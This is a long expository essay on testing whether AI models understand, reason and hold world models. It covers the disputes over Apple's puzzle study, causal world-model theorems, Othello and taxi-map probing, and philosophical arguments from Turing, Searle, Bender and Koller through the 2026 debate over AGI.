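*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, describes an experiment that could have either overstated or understated models' abilities. The researchers gave models puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models that reasoned before answering did well on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had room to reason more. Giving them the solution method didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers interpreted these results as evidence of a fundamental limit in the models.

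Critics said the test itself had imposed the limit. Alex Lawsen argued this in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as first author. He later said the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its points deserve an answer.

One concerns the length of the solution. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all within 64,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At about ten tokens a move:

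| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 or more disks, a complete answer was too long for the length limit, so those zeros are uninformative. But the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the list of moves fits easily. They may have declined to write out a thousand moves, or small slips could explain the failures. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will finish seven disks without an error 88% of the time, but ten disks only 36% of the time. Such slips show a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure, though a person with a pencil would share it.

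The critics' other point was about a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river by boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the critics were plainly right that the study counted these unsolvable cases as failures. But this doesn't explain the failures with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

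Lawsen's alternative was to ask for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and models could write it. This removes the side demand, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory, so the new test may overstate the ability.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when they could give the Hanoi solution in stages, so output length did not fully explain the difficulty. When given only solvable river puzzles, they solved ones with more than 100 pairs. But the number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty in this puzzle, because if the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across.

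The original study therefore found that early reasoning models were unreliable over long procedures. It didn't show that their reasoning was an illusion. The data would have shown this sooner if the researchers had checked that each puzzle was solvable and read the wrong answers at each puzzle size.

### Six principles from research on animals and infants

Mitchell argues that AI researchers could avoid such mistakes by adopting the practices of people who study minds that can't describe their own thinking. Mitchell's *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2026. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, a 2025 paper, makes a similar case for using methods from animal research, and warns against both understating and overstating a machine's capacities.

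She asks researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in anything that behaves a little like a person. For example, a monkey that seems to be grinning happily is in fact terrified. She also asks them to doubt every explanation, including their own, and to design experiments that could prove it wrong. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Many experts believed he could do arithmetic, and he succeeded even when his trainer was away. But he failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answer or whose faces the horse couldn't see. Hans had been watching for tiny changes in people's expressions that showed him when to stop tapping.

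The next three principles are to vary the items, find out how the system reaches its answers, and separate competence from performance. All three correspond to controls described above. The last principle is to study failures and publish negative results. For example, a 2007 study reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that infants preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first group responded with new experiments, and in 2024 a trial across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI conferences tend to reject this sort of follow-up as lacking novelty. The re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic and the replies to Apple's puzzles suggest that some follow-up work is now done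 anyway, though often after the original claim has spread.

### A protocol for one item

A tester could apply the controls to this invented item, which tests whether a model knows that ice melts in a warm room: "Nadia puts an ice cube in an empty cup, leaves the cup on the kitchen table and goes to work. In the evening she tips it over the sink. What comes out, water or an ice cube?"

1. **Check the item.** Ask at least 20 adults, and drop it if they disagree.
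2. **Write a twin.** In the second version, Nadia leaves the cup in the freezer, and the answer changes to an ice cube. Count the pair only if the model gets both right, which a guesser would do a quarter of the time.
3. **Hide part of it.** Show only the words "freezer" and "cup" with the two answers. A model could choose "ice cube" just because it goes with "freezer". So add a version in which Nadia takes the ice out of the freezer in the morning and leaves it on the table.
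4. **Change what shouldn't matter, then what should.** Rename Nadia and mention that five other cups are chipped. Then have her tip the cup after ten seconds, so that the answer becomes an ice cube.
5. **Change a rule.** Say that in this world ice melts only above 40°C and the kitchen is at 20°C. Ask separately whether ice would be solid at 30°C, to see whether the model has understood the rule.
6. **Ask for an explanation and a use.** Have the model explain melting, then invent a case in which something left out all day would not melt.
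7. **Look for hidden competence.** If it fails, accept "a puddle" as well as "water", give it room to reason, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. Read its mistakes before naming their cause.
8. **Repeat with a few hundred facts.** One item can't support a claim about common sense. Before running the full set, write down which other tests its scores should predict once model size is taken into account.

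## Whether success implies an internal model of the world

The ice-cube protocol shows how a system behaves, but not what inside it produces the behaviour. Causal understanding might seem to require a *world model*, an internal representation that a system can use to predict how a situation changes, including under its own actions. Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable behaviour needs one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can do without an internal one if it keeps sensing and reacting.

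People who think success does imply an internal model often cite a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the proof establishes only that at least one of the best possible regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. A device that does the same thing in every state would meet that condition. Two newer theorems from Google DeepMind are more informative.

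### An agent that copes with every change

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision to get as much *utility* as possible, where utility is a score for how well things turn out. Its *regret* is how far its average utility falls short of the best achievable. They proved that if regret stays small under a wide enough set of changes to the environment, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The main assumptions are:

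- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility. A weather forecaster meets this condition, but a driver doesn't.
- No single way of deciding is best in every possible environment.
- The agent knows what has changed.
- The changes cover every variable. They include fixing a variable's value, shifting or reversing its values, and choosing at random between such changes with any probabilities.

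To see how the proof works, suppose a commuter chooses between driving and taking the train before she knows whether there are roadworks or a traffic jam. Driving is worth 10 points on a clear road and 0 in a jam. The train is worth 6 points, or 4 if roadworks block the path to the station. A tester who knows these values, but not how roadworks and jams are connected, can work out the connection from her choices.

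1. The tester tells her that there will definitely be roadworks. With probability *q*, the tester will leave the traffic alone, and otherwise the tester will also create a jam.
2. She takes the train when *q* is low and drives when it is high. She switches when driving is also worth 4 points on average, so *q* × 10 × (1 − *j*) = 4, where *j* is the chance of a jam when there are roadworks and nobody interferes with the traffic. If she switches at *q* = 0.8, then *j* is 50%.
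3. The tester repeats this with no roadworks, so the train is worth 6. If she now switches at *q* = 0.75, the chance of a jam is 20%. Roadworks raise it from 20% to 50%, so they cause jams.
4. The tester then fixes the traffic and leaves the roadworks to chance. If her choices imply a 30% chance of roadworks with or without a jam, then jams don't cause roadworks.

Someone who only watched the street would notice that roadworks and jams go together, but couldn't tell which causes which. The commuter has to know this to choose well in all these cases.

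Small mistakes make the recovered model less precise. If her choices can be up to 0.2 points worse than the best, she might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.76 and *q* = 0.84 in the second step, and the tester could only place *j* between about 47% and 52%. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. Their results don't cover a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average.

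### An agent that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their agent's actions do affect what happens next. It can see the whole state of the environment and get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, the agent's choices determine an estimate *P̂* with

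|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

With *P* = 50% and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 10.5 percentage points for goals of 51 steps and about 1 point for goals of 5,001 steps.

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot will pull ten times on a stiff door that opens 30% of the time when pulled. Its first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most *r* times or that it will open more than *r* times. At *r* = 2, the better bet is "more than 2", which wins 62% of the time. At *r* = 3, it is "at most 3", which wins 65% of the time. A perfect robot therefore switches bets between *r* = 2 and *r* = 3. From that switch, we can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. With 1,000 pulls, the range would shrink to about a tenth of a percentage point.

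An agent that only pursues immediate results needs no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices place no useful limit on the probabilities. They also tested the method in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. It recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's condition may be stricter than necessary.

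The recovered model predicts the likely results of each action, but it is not fully causal, because it may not show which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one.

Both theorems concern the information in an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also contain a world model by their definition.

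Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result about goals to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives similar conclusions from low average regret. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the original theorems give the agent an explicit label for its task or environment. It studies agents that have to infer this from experience, so their memory must contain the information about the world.

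### Why a benchmark score doesn't meet the conditions

In the commuter's town, driving is better both with roadworks (5 points to 4) and without them (8 to 6). A program that always drives would therefore have zero regret in a test that only turned the roadworks on and off. It would contain no information about traffic, and it would fail only when the tester also interfered with the traffic.

The theorems don't apply to a system that has passed only a few such tests. With ten yes-or-no variables, a tester can leave each one alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no or reverse it. That makes over a million combinations, not counting random mixtures of them. To measure regret, testers also need to know the best possible result, which they rarely do outside artificial worlds. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to still have some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't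 show how much.

The theorem about goals is a little easier to apply, because its proof needs only *n* either-or goals to estimate one probability. Researchers could run the door procedure on a language model in a small artificial world. But ARC-AGI-3 sets one goal per game, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The game rules that Astra wrote down are better, though limited, evidence of an internal model.

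### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The theorems show what a capable agent must have learned, but training can't teach it a causal model that the data don't determine. Judea Pearl has argued that systems that only fit observed data can't get past association, the first rung of his ladder of causation. Language models do most of their learning by predicting text that people wrote, so his argument seems to rule out causal understanding in them.

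In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that passive training can teach more than this suggests. They trained an agent only to imitate records of an expert. In each record, the expert set each of five linked variables in turn to find out what it affected, then used the results to raise a target variable as far as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in these records, even indirectly, but in the test D was the main influence on E, and the agent had to experiment for itself. It earned close to the maximum reward. Four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given the target its highest value, matched the expert's choices less closely than the agent did.

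A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations missing from the training records.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and Chinchilla had to work out which property determined the object that earned a reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of the properties. When the third property determined the reward, Chinchilla could discover this by experiment, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

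This is consistent with Pearl's mathematics, because the records contained interventions and the agent still had to act during the test to discover the new link. But experimental results are still evidence about interventions when someone only reads about them, and the internet contains many reports of trials, repairs and debugging sessions. Passive training alone is therefore a poor reason to deny that a language model understands causes.

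The experiments were far from everyday conditions, though. The causal systems were small and free of feedback loops, the expert's experiments were nearly ideal, and the researchers chose Chinchilla's examples by how well they worked for the other two properties. Ordinary web text may teach the strategy much less reliably.

### Finding a board inside a network

Researchers who have access to a network's internals can look for a model directly. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. A *linear probe* gives each possible answer *k* a score that is just a weighted sum of the activations *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, and picks the answer with the highest score:

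score(*k*) = *w*ₖ₁*x*₁ + *w*ₖ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖₘ*x*ₘ

The best-known probes use the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves, such as "C5", without the board or the rules. The move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A copy trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%, so the model hadn't simply memorized games.

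Li and colleagues (a different group from those behind METER and the paired car-wash questions) then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

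In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes also work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". Earlier linear probes had failed because they labelled discs by colour. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a weighted sum can't easily account for that switch. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

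As with the classifiers trained on V-JEPA 2, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Even an untrained network retains some trace of the moves, and linear probes of it beat the 47% error rate of always answering "empty". To find out whether the network used its information about the board, Li and colleagues altered that information inside the network:

1. They chose a disc to flip, for example from white to black on square E6.
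2. They adjusted the activations in small steps, each in the direction that made the probe more confident that E6 was black.
3. They did the same in the later layers, which would otherwise have brought back information about the original board.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The predictions changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that simple linear changes also work, even for positions outside the training data. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes later work that found the network first updates this representation and then computes the legal moves from it. Because most earlier studies had used small models, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*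 (2025) tested seven types of model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It argues that its methods give more direct evidence.

The probes mainly detected the current state of the game, but a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense also has to give the probable results of every action. Othello is also unusually easy to probe, because its whole world is 64 squares and researchers know exactly what to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of what a model would need to represent about a kitchen.

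### Street maps and planets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, a network had to predict the next turn. The best one, trained on random routes, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets. They compared this map with maps drawn from deliberately corrupted real routes, to check whether a few random errors in otherwise good routes could explain the result. The network's performance also fell sharply when they forced it to take frequent detours. They concluded that it was far from having learned the real map.

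Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random routes and found a largely accurate map. The pattern of activations for an intersection encoded exactly the right set of legal moves 99.4% of the time. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and then a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. When they moved the taxi's position in this internal map next to its destination, the network's next move reached the destination at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, although "at least once" is a lenient standard.

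The network failed mainly because it lost track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns. The signal for the true position can weaken late in a long ride, and the signal for a wrong intersection may then override it. Vafa and colleagues' test destinations were typically 32 moves away, while training rides began nine moves from their destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference between these patterns, the probability of an illegal move fell by between 63% and 90%, depending on the type of failure. The earlier comparison could not rule out this explanation because randomly corrupting real routes poorly reproduces the errors caused by losing track of position.

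The network also represents the direction of its destination separately from the streets. Without that representation, it still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant destinations. So a system can have a good map and still navigate badly, and its failures alone don't show which part is at fault. Vafa and colleagues were still right that nobody should rely on the network for directions. Beckmann and colleagues' main analysis covers only this network, so it doesn't show that networks trained on other routes also have accurate maps.

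*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by a group that again included Vafa, tested a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets. The researchers gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the forces on the planets, and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn this task easily, but this model's predictions fitted a nonsensical law of gravity.

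However, a model can predict an orbit without representing forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained them, so the model may have learned something narrower that was enough for its task. The taxi study is also a reason for caution, since a model can fail to use what it represents. Transfer, though, depends on how a model extrapolates. Models that did better on this kind of test also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the same laws.

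### Symbols inside a language model

Similar methods can show how a network applies an abstract rule. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama3-70B, an openly available model, solves puzzles like "cup pen cup, dog hat dog, fish lamp …", where the next word should be "fish". The paper traces the answer to three groups of *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Heads in the early layers replace each word with a symbol for its role, so that "fish lamp" becomes *A B*. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of symbols with *A*. Heads in the later layers then look up which word *A* stands for.

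The middle step works on roles, so the same mechanism can handle any words. This is better evidence of abstraction than a correct answer, which a model could also produce from familiar word sequences, as critics suspected GPT-3 did with letter strings. But continuing a short pattern is much easier than solving most ARC puzzles, and the three groups of heads don't explain how a model finds a rule with several interacting parts.

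*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tracked how the same kind of mechanism developed in networks trained from scratch on similar sequences. Networks trained on few words and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics, and developed the symbolic mechanism only after further training. The same network could therefore succeed for different reasons at different times, and its score on familiar sequences might not reveal the change. Llama3-70B dates from 2024 and is well behind today's frontier. Outside researchers can't repeat Yang and colleagues' analysis on most frontier models because developers keep the necessary activations private.

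## Whether any test could show understanding

Yang and colleagues traced how Llama3-70B continues a pattern, but a sceptic could accept every step they found and still deny that the model understands the pattern. Part of the disagreement is over what "understands" means. Saying that a model understands that ice melts can mean that it reliably and flexibly answers questions about ice, including ones about unfamiliar situations. It can also mean that the model has the right internal organisation, for instance that it represents the room's temperature and uses this to work out the answer. Or it can mean that the word "ice" is about ice for the model, or even that the model experiences something when it processes the word.

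A behavioural test measures reliable use but gives only indirect evidence of internal organisation, by ruling out some of the ways a system could have produced its answers. Probes give more direct evidence of that organisation, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends combining behavioural evidence with evidence of what a model represents and how it uses those representations. Whether any test can bear on meaning or experience is disputed. The two are also separable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

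### Judging by behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

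To pass the Turing test, a machine has to convince people that it is human at least 30% of the time. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, according to an article for the university by Erika Johnson. They judged the actual humans to be human much less often.

The argument that people usually take from Turing's paper goes a step further than the game:

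1. We can't observe other people's thoughts, so we credit them with thinking because of how they behave.
2. We have no good reason to demand more of a machine.
3. So if a machine behaves as well as a person, we should credit it with thinking too.

Turing used the first premise against the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. The Wikipedia article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* recounts Turing's reply that we can't know that anyone else has emotions either.

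Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use the whole argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, to argue that language models have general intelligence. Replying to them in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the second premise because we know that other people have human brains, as well as how they behave. He compares this to buying fruit. A shopper can normally recognise an apple at a glance, but not if they know that people have been making convincing imitations.

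This seems right, and the comparison works particularly well for systems that learned from human writing. But it shows only that good behaviour is weaker evidence of thinking in a machine than in a person, not that it is no evidence.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass Turing's test in the stupidest possible way:

1. In principle, a machine could store a sensible reply to everything an interrogator might type in a conversation of a given length.
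2. It would pass any test of that length by looking up its replies, without being intelligent.
3. So intelligence isn't just a matter of giving the right replies.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If the interrogator types 100 words and has only ten sensible choices for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin, who uses the same example against Chen and colleagues, accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant, because the example is about what intelligence is.

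He is right that if intelligence were simply the right behaviour, the table would be intelligent whatever its size. But testers usually want to know what produced an actual machine's answers, and a table too large to exist can't have produced them. For example, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A network with a trillion connection strengths can't store a separate answer for each, so if it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly without a calculator, it must have a method that covers many cases at once. The score is then evidence about how the network is organised internally. The method could still be a patchwork of shortcuts, much as the critics who call models "causal parrots" suspect, so testers also need the controls described earlier.

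### The Chinese room

A program written by Roger Schank's group at Yale could answer questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burnt, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle asked whether such a program understood the story.

John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

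1. A person could carry out any computer program by following rules about the shapes of symbols.
2. He could do so without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and allowed that another machine with the same causal powers could think too.

According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. To anyone who insisted that a second system inside the man understood Chinese, Searle would say that this system had only rules for which squiggle follows which.

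Searle's answer isn't conclusive, because a process in a man's head can do things that the man can't explain or even notice. His eyes and brain work out how far away a cup is, though he couldn't say how. But Searle also complains, rightly, that the only reason anyone has given for thinking the system understands is that its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough was the original question.

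The *robot reply* is that the symbols lack any connection to things in the world. If the computer had cameras and limbs, its symbol for a hamburger could be linked to actual hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* relates the reply to theories on which a word refers to something because of a causal link between them. Searle thought the reply conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He added that the man in the room could unknowingly receive some of his symbols from a camera and send others to motors. The concession matters less now than it did in 1980, since many models accept images and some control robots.

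Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so no test score can count for or against his argument. The important question is whether *functionalism* is true. This is the view that mental states depend on their causal roles and not on what the system is made of. If functionalism is true, the right internal organisation would be enough for meaning, and methods like those used on the Othello network could provide evidence of that organisation. Otherwise, those methods can't settle whether a system understands any more than a test can.

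### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to make an argument about language models. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in place of the other. It does well at small talk, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has no useful advice because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

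1. The meaning of a word connects it to something outside language, including what speakers intend by it.
2. A system that learns only from text receives the words without those things.
3. So it can't learn what words mean.

The best reply is that text carries a lot of information about the world, because that is what people write about. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a collection of passages from the *Nature* comment, claims that language compresses human knowledge of reality and that models can apply this knowledge outside language, such as to suggest the next biology experiment. The Othello network is a small demonstration, since it developed a representation of the board from lists of moves alone.

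A system can therefore learn from text how things in the world are arranged, so the octopus seems to have failed more because it saw too few messages about bears. Whether it would also know that "bear" refers to bears is a separate question, which raises the same dispute over functionalism.

Text also leaves things out. A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) says legal scholars have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The proposed explanation is that the models learned from written judgments, which omit many of the real reasons for decisions.

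Unlike Searle's room, the octopus thought experiment includes a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when someone needs help with something new. A current chatbot would probably give reasonable advice about the bear, but this question is no longer a good test because the internet has plenty of advice about bears and many discussions of the octopus.

### Opinion in 2022

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, write that AI researchers had generally agreed that their systems didn't understand the data they processed, but had recently become divided. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

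People who thought models understood language pointed to their fluency and test scores. Critics replied that people readily see understanding in anything that talks, and that the scores could come from shortcuts. One model, BERT, came close to human performance on a test of arguments, but it did little better than guessing once researchers changed the test so that words such as "not" no longer predicted the answer. Mitchell and Krakauer thought very large models might use complex statistical patterns to get near-perfect scores on any such test.

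In their view, human understanding rests on mental models of causes, which let people draw analogies, reason about counterfactuals, intervene to test a hypothesis and explain what they know. They thought AI systems lacked these abilities, apart from limited signs in the largest models. That description is out of date, since frontier models now solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games by experimenting and wrote down their rules. They also described human understanding as needing little data, and AI models still need more.

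Mitchell and Krakauer left open whether statistical patterns on a large enough scale could do everything that human understanding does. If they could, it might no longer make sense to call them shortcuts.

### The claim that machines have caught up

Chen and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Johnson describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is expert work such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that frontier models have reached the first two tiers and that few people reach the third.

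They also reject several further requirements. They argue that a body isn't necessary, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Having goals of one's own isn't necessary either, they say, because an oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent. They think a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, and testers can check whether a system does this reliably. On METER's counterfactual questions, for example, two leading models of 2025 scored about 18 points lower than people.

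*Nature* later published replies. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, objects that artificial general intelligence originally meant robust and flexible competence, including in new situations, and that benchmark scores don't establish this. It adds that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they haven't seen before, but nobody infers that they reason abstractly.

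Their most useful evidence comes from an experiment on rating news sources. Models often gave the same final ratings as people, but they remained confident when people withheld judgement for lack of evidence. This difference shows up in behaviour once a test includes enough uncertain cases, so it isn't purely a difference in hidden processes. Their economic evidence, such as the small share of firms reporting significant returns from AI, is weaker because returns also depend on how firms use it.

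Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we have no rival explanation for human behaviour, whereas we can already explain a language model's behaviour by how it predicts text. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that text prediction can't fully explain. But a computer's behaviour always has a full mechanical explanation, and presumably a brain's does too. The Othello network was also trained only to predict the next move, and it does so partly by representing the board, so knowing how a system was trained doesn't tell us which abilities it acquired.

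Others object to the question itself. Daniel Story, in the Daily Nous discussion, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, insists that we must settle what intelligence is before asking how to detect it. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim of AGI to functionalism. *Turing cycles* (2026) treats human-level intelligence as a set of intertwined abilities, so a model may have it in one sense but not in another. The uneven abilities of models like GPT-5 support that view.

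### Moving the goalposts

Chen and colleagues complain that some sceptics predict machines will fail at tasks just beyond what they have already achieved, and move the prediction to harder tasks each time a machine succeeds. A 2024 blog post has the same complaint as its title, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended the sceptics' practice, arguing that scientists don't settle an empirical question with a single benchmark and need more sensitive tests as they learn more. His argument justifies replacing a test when somebody has found a fault in it, such as the giveaway words in the test of arguments, but it gives little reason to replace one just because a machine passed it.

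One way to tell these cases apart is to look at what people said, before they knew the result, would count as evidence of understanding. The first three conditions in the table predate current models, and critics set the other three in 2026.

| | What would count | Whether a behavioural test could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Interrogators choose correctly no more than 70% of the time | Yes, and GPT-4.5 did well enough |
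| Searle | Causal powers equal to the brain's | No |
| Bender and Koller | More than text to learn from | Only their prediction of failure |
| Maudlin | Processes suitably similar to ours | Not from the output alone |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Robustness, success in new situations, pursuit of its own goals | Yes, but they set no pass mark |
| Vannacci | Behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain | No |

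The charge of moving the goalposts doesn't apply to Searle or Maudlin, because neither ever accepted performance as a sufficient test. When a reader asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, he said no. Since they wouldn't accept a model's successes as evidence, they can't cite its mistakes as support either. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which claims that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence, is consistent about this and warns against treating poor benchmark results as proof.

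Other sceptics do argue from mistakes. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes how Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected errors as evidence that language models lack understanding. If an error is evidence against understanding, its disappearance in later models should be some evidence for it, unless there is reason to think that developers fixed only that error. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could avoid the charge by naming a robustness test and a score in advance.

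Chen and colleagues should also have to say what would count against their claim. They don't think that inventing facts, learning slowly or lacking independent goals disqualifies a model, and they say general intelligence has no sharp threshold. Few failures could then count against their claim, though persistent failure on counterfactual questions should.

### Double standards

Chen and colleagues also accuse critics of demanding more from machines than from people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make this charge most carefully in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, where they identify two mistakes.

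The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. Psychologists are wary of this mistake with people, but Millière and Rathkopf think AI researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to discount good scores. In one study, people beat language models at sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

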